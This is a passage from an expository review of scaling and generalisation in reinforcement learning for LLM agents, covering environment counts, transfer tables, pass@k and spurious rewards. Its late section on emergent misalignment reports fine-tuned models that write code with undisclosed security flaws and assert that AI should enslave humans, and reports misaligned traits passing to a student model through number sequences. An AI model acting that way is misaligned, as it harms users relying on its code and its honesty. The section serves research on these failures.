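To test whether these results help a developer divide a budget, He and colleagues fitted an allocation rule to small runs with the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. They then used the rule to plan a run with a 14-billion-weight model and four times the largest budget in those runs, which gave 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 rollouts per combination. The rule predicted a success rate of 51.7 per cent, and the agent reached 51.3 per cent. The success rate was 42.9 per cent when nearly the whole budget went to rollouts, and 47.3 per cent when a rule borrowed from pretraining divided the data budget equally among the three counts.

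A correct prediction at a larger scale is good evidence that the chosen mix works. The comparison with 42.9 per cent is weaker evidence about data, because the paper's rollout-heavy plan also keeps the model small, so some of the 8.4-point difference may come from model size. The generator could produce only 384 different structures, so 116 of the 500 environments repeated a structure.

The rule doesn't follow from the paper's cost formula, in which total spending is the sum of each count times its price. According to the rule, the best number of environments grows with the budget $C$ as $C^{0.34}$, and tasks, rollouts and model size grow more slowly. With 32 times the budget, a developer would buy at most $32^{0.34}$, or about 3.2, times as much of any of these, leaving most of the money unspent. The measured success rates don't depend on this derivation, but a developer shouldn't use the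 rule to plan a much larger run.

Prices can also make tasks the better purchase, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In domains with several worlds, new structure and new tasks have similar exponents, but a synthetic environment costs 23 times as much as a task, so they recommend buying tasks.

That recommendation needs a qualification, because an exponent gives the return on doubling a count, and doubling requires as many new items as the developer already has. With 256 environments and 10,240 tasks, doubling the environments costs about \$1,050 and doubling the tasks about \$1,840. Tasks are cheaper to double only when there are fewer than about 23 per environment. (This still ignores any difference in the loss attributed to each.)

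The paper puts the break-even price of a new world at roughly \$40. A software repository with working tests and a reliable checker may well cost more than that. In software, tests are slow and many rollouts fail. When He and colleagues included these costs, the rule no longer favoured environments over tasks.

They also warn that their results may not carry over to the largest models. The experiments on data used models of at most 14 billion weights, though a separate fit for model size went up to 32 billion. Pretraining may already have taught larger models to handle many kinds of tools, in which case more environments might teach them less. The evidence on worlds is also limited to at most 11 repositories, 8 apps and 4 websites.

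### What environment curves leave uncontrolled

Many other papers plot an agent's performance against the number of training environments. Most of the curves rise, but the experiments behind them usually change several things at once. A 2026 survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, still lists scaling laws for environments as future work.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator called Agent World Model. A language model takes an idea for an app, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks for it, then writes a database, tools and checking code to support those tasks. The generator produced 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each.

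Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 or 526 of these environments and tested it on three outside benchmarks. Performance dropped severely with 10 environments, which they attributed to overfitting. It was much better with 100 and improved further with 526.

The number of tasks very probably grew with the number of environments. The largest run had 3,315 tasks, or about six per environment. It trained for up to 96 steps with 64 tasks each, so the agent saw each task about twice. At the same rate, 10 environments would supply about 63 tasks, and a run of equal length would repeat each one nearly 100 times. The poor result could therefore come from repeating a few dozen tasks as much as from having few environments. The experiment by He and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same 10,240 tasks at every point.

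*Agent-World* (2026), a different project with a similar name, extends the curve to 1,978 environments. It built databases from web pages and had a coding agent write tools for them. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4 per cent with no environments to 38.5 per cent with all 1,978. The score rose most between 10 and 500 environments, and less after that.

The starting score of 18.4 is the untrained Qwen3-8B model's average on those four tests. The final agent was trained first on 40,000 recorded rollouts by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The full gain of 20 points therefore seems to include the effect of imitating the stronger model. Half of the gain comes from a single web search test, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The results between 10 and 1,978 environments are better evidence than the total gain, but the paper doesn't say that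 the number of tasks stayed fixed there either.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The paper suggests that the later environments contained overlapping tools or tasks. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even without overlap.

In *CompoWorld*, every added example comes with its own new environment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four kinds of environment improved performance on maths tests more than 25,000 real coding problems did. The two sets differed in the source of the problems and the kind of reasoning as well as the number of environments.

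More environments can also make an agent worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with images and text. At 256 training samples per environment, their in-distribution success rate peaked at 66.3 per cent with 40 environments and fell to 42.1 per cent with 160. The larger set had four times as much data, so a shortage of examples per environment can't explain the fall. A carefully chosen subset with less than a fifth of the data did better than the full set. One possible reason is that some environments require conflicting behaviour, so their gradients point in opposing directions.

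Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Their generator has separate controls for the variety of tools, tasks and databases. They trained 849 models of four sizes, using a total of 458,752 tasks, and fitted a law that predicts performance from the amount and mix of data. As the amount of data grew, increasing the variety of tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks.

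This agrees with He and colleagues about tools, and it is more persuasive than any of the curves that count only environments. The result for databases is harder to compare. He and colleagues would count a database organised in a new way as new structure, but new records in the same tables as content, which had very little effect in their control. If Szot and colleagues mostly varied how the databases were organised, the two studies agree. If they mostly varied the records, content matters more for tool-using agents than we would expect from the exponent of 0.07 for maths and code.

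## Training in one environment and testing in others

A scaling curve for environments gives one average score per training run, which can hide a gain on one test and a loss on another. A more direct test of breadth is to train an agent on one kind of task, test it on all the others, and record each gain and loss in a *transfer table*.

### A transfer table for five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, made such a table for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. In WebShop, the agent shops in a simulated online store. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and in BabyAI the agent moves around a grid to reach objects. Each agent trained by reinforcement learning in one environment and attempted every test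 task eight times. The table shows the change in the larger model's score, in points out of 100:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
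| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Training added an average of 41 points in the agent's own environment (in bold) and 3.4 in the others. Even the 3.4 slightly overstates how much the training transferred, because about 60 per cent of it comes from the BabyAI column. Without that column, the average is 1.7. Every kind of training helped on BabyAI, and Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI requiring little background knowledge. The agents may also have learned some general habit, such as giving valid commands.

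The largest transfer, from SearchQA to WebShop, is easier to believe because both environments involve searching and the smaller model also gained 7.7 points. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

The largest loss is harder to explain. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions, which WebShop lacks. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and so failed in WebShop. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after BabyAI training, which doesn't fit this explanation. The table has no error ranges, so some of the larger entries may be partly due to chance.

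Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the 7-billion-weight model solved them before training. Training it on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks. They recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, though this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten comparisons.

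They also trained agents in several environments. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft kept almost all of its WebShop score (86.3 against 86.5) and did slightly better on TextCraft than an agent trained only there. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them. So one model can learn all five, but training in all of them leaves no unfamiliar environment to test it in.

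After training in two environments in sequence, agents gained an average of 3.8 points in the three environments they had not trained in, hardly more than the 3.4 after training in one. The gains varied widely across the 20 ordered pairs. ALFWorld followed by SearchQA gave +15.1, while ALFWorld followed by WebShop gave −4.9 and WebShop followed by ALFWorld gave +7.5. Adding a second environment therefore didn't reliably improve performance in unfamiliar ones. This doesn't contradict the scaling studies, which used up to hundreds of environments.

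### Sokoban against household chores

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which environments are best for training an agent when nobody knows where it will be used. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a grid puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck), and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

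The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. They then ran reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, with three runs each:

| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
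| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** | −2.2 |

Every score outside the training environment is lower than before training. When Liu and colleagues say that Sokoban generalises well, they mean that training on it lowered these scores less than training on ALFWorld or WebShop did. This is still surprising, because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld consists of realistic chores. Agents trained on Sokoban even did better in the laboratory than agents trained on ALFWorld, whose chores resemble laboratory tasks.

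They propose that two properties of an environment matter. One is the *richness of the state*, or how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other is the *difficulty of planning*, measured by the average length of an attempt, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50 steps. Sokoban scores high on both (3,114 characters and 44.0 steps). WebShop has rich states but needs less planning (3,063 characters and 33.9 steps), and ALFWorld has sparse states (1,572 characters and 42.0 steps). SciWorld, where training did the least damage, has 2,851 characters and 43.5 steps.

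The ranking covers only four environments, so many other properties would fit it equally well. The planning measure is nearly the same for ALFWorld and Sokoban. It counts each failure as 50 steps, so it partly measures how often the starting model fails. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

So they tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, the text might mention that a wall is blue. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. In six comparisons, including three that started from a model without the fine-tuning, 11 of the 15 scores in other environments rose. This is good evidence that irrelevant text helps, but it may help by teaching the agent to ignore distractions, in which case an environment with more useful information wouldn't necessarily have the same benefit.

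Another possible explanation for the ranking is that agents that learn more in their training environment forget more elsewhere. Agents trained on ALFWorld gained 61 points there, while those trained on Sokoban gained 36. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, which raised the gain to 68 points. Sokoban still ranked above ALFWorld overall, but its advantage in the laboratory disappeared (9.7 against 10.0 per cent).

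Xi and colleagues found that ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points, while Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the score by 7.8. The starting model is a likely reason for the difference, because the Llama model had already been trained on WebShop and could lose some of that ability. ALFWorld training also lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.8 in the fine-tuned model, but raised it from 12.5 to 14.0 in the model without fine-tuning. Transfer results therefore depend on the starting model as well as the environments.

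### Counting successes over many attempts

The tables so far show average success rates. An average can rise because the agent solves new problems, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish these cases using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds.

Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed. Pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts at random. The share of possible picks that contain only failures is $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so the estimate is

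$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With one success in ten attempts, pass@1 is $1 - 9/10 = 0.1$. For $k = 5$, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them miss the success, so pass@5 is 0.5. Treating the success rate as exactly 0.1 would give $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. Researchers then average the estimate over the problems in a test.

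Now take a test of 100 problems. Before training, a model solves 60 of them with a chance of 0.1 per attempt and never solves the rest. One kind of training raises the chance on the same 60 problems to 0.5. Another leaves the chance at 0.1 but extends it to 20 new problems:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 34 | 60 |
| More reliable on the same problems | 30 | 60 | 60 |
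| Able to solve 20 new problems | 8 | 46 | 80 |

The more reliable model scores far higher on pass@1. With 64 attempts, however, it does no better than the untrained model, and the model with new abilities scores clearly higher than both.

Real results are harder to interpret, because no number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. Guessing can also make a model appear to solve problems it can't. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for 64 per cent of the problems.

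### Four coding environments against one

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the coding study from the previous section, used pass@k in this way. Its comparison of synthetic problems with 25,000 real ones changed several things at once, so a second comparison is more useful. That comparison kept the total at 20,000 synthetic problems, with either all of them in one environment or 5,000 in each of four.

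In the training environment, the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. In the other three environments, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

Spreading the problems over four environments gave better results on maths, which was out-of-distribution for all of these models. On new coding problems, the four-environment model was slightly less likely than the single-environment model to succeed on the first attempt (pass@1), but it solved more problems within ten attempts (pass@10). Its pass@10 was also higher than that of the model trained on the 25,000 real problems. Ten attempts are too few to show that the untrained model could not solve the extra problems.

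The maths gain probably isn't due to synthetic data as such. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic program-writing problems to the 25,000 real ones, the same model's maths scores stayed level or fell slightly. Using 81,000 real problems instead of 25,000 didn't help much either, as results levelled off early with both. But one of the three added environments, predicting a program's output, could be responsible for the whole gain, because it requires working through a calculation step by step, much as maths problems do. A run with 20,000 problems of that kind alone would have tested this.

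### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at what they can already do. They compared models before and after training on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the untrained ones usually caught up and often overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts.

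In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the model was much more reliable and solved about as many problems as before, with a difference of about seven. After 450 steps, it solved about 43 fewer. Three of the five other training algorithms tested left pass@256 slightly above the untrained model's. The evidence that short training adds no abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes them, but longer training clearly reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

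The trained model could still have gained some problems and lost others without this showing in the averages. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had missed, and missed four that the untrained model had solved.

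The training method may explain why new abilities are rare. The usual algorithms have the model attempt each problem several times, often eight, and compare each attempt's reward with the average. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all eight fail more than 99 per cent of the time. Training on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limitation, and Yue and colleagues found that it raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

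To check whether the untrained model's successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. This is evidence against lucky guessing, but one of the two solutions they print in full reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel. It gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

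In a 2026 reply, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model as an agent on 200 questions that require a search tool. Some needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On 100 new questions of this kind, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts and the untrained agent solved 77. Training gained five questions and lost one, a split that chance alone would produce about a fifth of the time. When 100 questions that needed two independent searches are included, the totals are ten gained and two lost, which is less likely to be due to chance.

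The agent was not trained on the study's maths problems, and it gained three of them and lost three, which shows how much noise to expect. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new abilities, but they also find that it works by shifting probability among strategies the model already had. That finding is closer to Yue and colleagues' position than Zhai and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

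An agent fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions did worse, solving only 73 of the two-in-sequence questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and the reverse happened only once, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports that ordinary training leaves average pass@256 slightly below the untrained model's. It proposes choosing training problems near the limit of what the model can do, and counts the problems that the untrained model missed in 256 attempts but the model trained this way solved. Such counts need a control because some of those misses were bad luck, and the untrained model would solve a few of the problems if it had another 256 attempts.

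In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much help an untrained model needs to match a trained one. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-weight model's pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the untrained model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone.

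The untrained model could evidently carry out most of the steps. But the few borrowed tokens came from a model that had learned where to use them, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not give the same benefit. Whether knowing which step to take next counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

I think most of the measured gain in maths comes from greater reliability. The evidence that agents gain new abilities is suggestive but comes from a handful of questions. Yue and colleagues studied models of at most 32 billion weights and left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the untrained one, so their result doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

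### Tests that are less independent than they look

Transfer tables and pass@k both depend on tests that are separate from the training data. The simplest failure is a leak, where a test problem also appears in the training set. Zhang and colleagues had to remove AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from a popular training collection before using those years as a test. One year of AIME has 30 problems, so one memorised answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Leaks into the original pretraining data are harder to find. They could also distort the dispute over new abilities, because a model that has partly memorised an answer will appear able to solve the problem before any further training.

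A test can also contain new tasks in a familiar world. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, raised agents' success in eight-room text adventures from 7 to 51 per cent by training them on two-room versions. They call this cross-environment generalisation, but the game and its commands are the same. When they instead fine-tuned a model on ALFWorld and then began reinforcement learning in the text adventures, its performance quickly collapsed.

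Such tests can still show the effects of variety within a world. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained agents on equal amounts of data, either from ALFWorld's pick-and-place tasks or from four other types of chore. The agents trained on the other four did better even at picking and placing (82 against 63 per cent). This does not show whether they would do better outside the household.

The third problem is that a model can gain points by learning how to answer. Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, then let it generate the rest. This alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably prompts a style of working that the model could already use.

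Answer format may matter even more when the untrained model gets no examples to follow. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, 150 steps of training raised pass@1 on MATH500, a different set of maths problems, from 34.5 to 74.4 per cent. But the untrained model had already solved 96.2 per cent of these problems at least once in 256 attempts, and Yue and colleagues note that untrained models often format their answers badly. Some of the 40-point gain almost certainly comes from answering in the expected form rather than from transfer, and the same may be true of large gains from training on a single example. One way to check would be to train a comparison model on very easy problems in the same format and see how much of the gain remains.

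## Very narrow datasets with broad effects

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) doubled a model's average score on six maths tests by training it on a single problem. This is surprising because copies of one problem all push the weights in much the same direction, so one would expect the model to learn that problem and little else.

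### One problem about a sail

The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet? The formula $P = kAV^3$ gives $k = 1/256$, so $V$ is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour. The answer key's 12.8 is slightly wrong.

The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a base model with 1.5 billion weights and a lot of maths in its pretraining. Even before the extra training, it usually got every step right except the cube root, and 58 per cent of its answers were 12.7. At each training step it made 1,024 attempts at the problem. Wang and colleagues compared this with training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one, and with several controls (all scores in per cent):

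| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 22.2 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 17.1 | 50.6 | 32.4 | 33.6 | 8.3 | 35.9 |
| Sail problem | 72.8 | 15.4 | 51.6 | 29.8 | 33.5 | 7.1 | 35.0 |
| Only its last step, the cube root | 65.4 | 9.6 | 45.9 | 23.2 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Sail problem, rewarding only the format | 65.4 | 8.8 | 43.8 | 22.1 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 29.2 |
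| None, but with the solved sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 8.3 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 25.6 | 5.4 | 25.5 |

The effect didn't depend on choosing a particular problem, since each of the 14 tested individually raised the MATH500 score. Twelve raised it to between 64 and 74 per cent. Of the other two, one with a wrong answer key raised it to 54 per cent, and one that was too hard raised it to 45 per cent. Problems from one branch of maths didn't reliably help most in that branch.

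Outside maths, the gains were small. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 48.0 to 52.0 per cent after training on the sail problem and to 55.8 after training on a geometry problem. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the score to 42.2.

All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same six tests. This should affect comparisons between trained models less than the gains over the untrained model.

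### Improving after the problem is solved

The model was already solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

This is possible because the training also included a bonus for varied output, so occasional attempts still failed. A group of eight attempts gives no signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The algorithm divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight fails, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failed attempt gets a weight of about −2.6 and each correct one about +0.4. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, about five of the 1,024 attempts in a step would still fail.

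Without the bonus, improvement mostly stopped after about step 150. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the bonus makes the model try different approaches, and that training on the one problem penalises those that lead to errors. This explanation fits the results reasonably well.

By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct calculations with gibberish in several languages. Its solutions to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74 per cent on MATH500. By then it had attempted the sail problem about 1.9 million times, so it had a lot of practice despite the tiny dataset.

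### Answer format and test leaks

The format control rewards any attempt from which the checker can extract a final answer, right or wrong. It produced two-thirds of the average gain, 11.6 of 17.4 points. Training on the cube root alone did barely better than this control. Most of the improvement therefore did not require rewarding correct answers.

But "format" covers more than putting the answer in a box. About 40 per cent of the untrained model's MATH500 responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from reaching an answer. When a second model checked for the right answer anywhere in the response, it found one in 36 per cent of responses before training and 75 per cent afterwards. The trained model therefore did reach more correct answers, though perhaps largely because it finished more solutions.

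Better prompting can produce much of this gain without training. Putting the solved sail problem in the prompt raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.4 to 37.4 per cent, while training on it gave 40.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below those from standard evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when it was tested properly.

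Leaked test problems are another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8 per cent. On a test published after the Qwen model, neither model could complete any of the problems. The MATH-500 gain is therefore suspect. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, training on the sail problem added only 2.5 points, less than one problem out of 30.

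But leaks can't explain every gain. Training on the sail problem raised the same Qwen model's Minerva score from 11.0 to 27.9 per cent, even though the model could complete the text of only 0.4 per cent of the Minerva problems. Format better explains this increase, since rewarding format alone produced about two-thirds of the smaller model's Minerva gain.

### Rewards that contain no information

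If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B several kinds of bad reward. Its starting score on MATH-500 was 49.4 per cent:

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
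| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem training on ten models. It worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

They traced part of the difference to how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. The solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to $0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0$, or 59.5 per cent. This increase is about half of the measured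 gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the rest.

Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so using Python helps only a model that is good at it.

Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits under random rewards to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one batch of attempts can change a token's probability. In a typical setting, once the new probability is more than 1.2 times the old one, the algorithm ignores further pushes upwards but still counts pushes downwards. Below 0.8 times, it ignores pushes downwards but still counts pushes upwards. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the effects of the two limits roughly cancel under random rewards. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability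 can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and it pushes the probability back up, so likely tokens tend to become more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by training Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards helped steadily but random ones didn't.

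Memorisation can't fully explain the effect, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used new synthetic word problems, random rewards raised the accuracy of one OLMo-2 version from 13.5 to 40.3 per cent on average, but results varied widely across runs and versions. Four of that version's eight runs reached 59 per cent or more, and only three of the twelve versions from the same stage of training gained more than 10 points on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls it open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The mechanism does seem unresolved, but all sides agree that the result depends heavily on the model's earlier training.

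### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Narrow data can also have broad effects in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

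In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the insecure code was identical, the number of coding skills in the dataset can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters.

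A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's answers come from one of two characters it learned in pretraining, a conscientious one with a probability of 99.9 per cent and a malicious one with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The malicious one puts flaws in 80 per cent of its programs and the conscientious one in 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each flawed program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16. Three flawed programs raise the odds from 1:999 to about 4:1. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would include it, and the odds would stay the same.

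Fine-tuning doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, and the toy model overestimates the effect. It predicts that a model trained on 6,000 examples would almost always be malicious, but GPT-4o was still usually harmless after that training. Harmful answers were more common when prompts asked for answers formatted as Python code. The shift was broad, but it was strongest on prompts that resembled the training data.

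Datasets without code can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions paired with bad advice in each of several fields, and every set caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned in this way wrote sequences of numbers, and training a student model on them could make it misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A developer could not foresee this from a list of the skills or topics in such a dataset.

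### Why the effect spreads

Any explanation has to account for why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), other researchers have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. The paper investigates whether the cause is how similarly the original model represents the training examples and the test questions. By the dot-product rule, a weight change that affects many prompts at once could spread in this way.

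Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the original model affects emergent misalignment. Its activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried clearly left the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion weights. Only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned consistently. Models that were better aligned at the start worsened more (a correlation of −0.60), though this may be partly because a model with a high score has more room to fall. The size threshold probably doesn't apply to other datasets. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a 32-billion-weight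 coding model, and report that others found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate of misalignment changes substantially with the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes why the misalignment spreads as an open question.

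### Teaching and eliciting

In both cases, training seems mainly to have changed which existing behaviour the model shows. This is usually called *eliciting*, as opposed to *teaching* the model something it couldn't do before. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate the two, since both measures can improve with more data whether training elicits or teaches.

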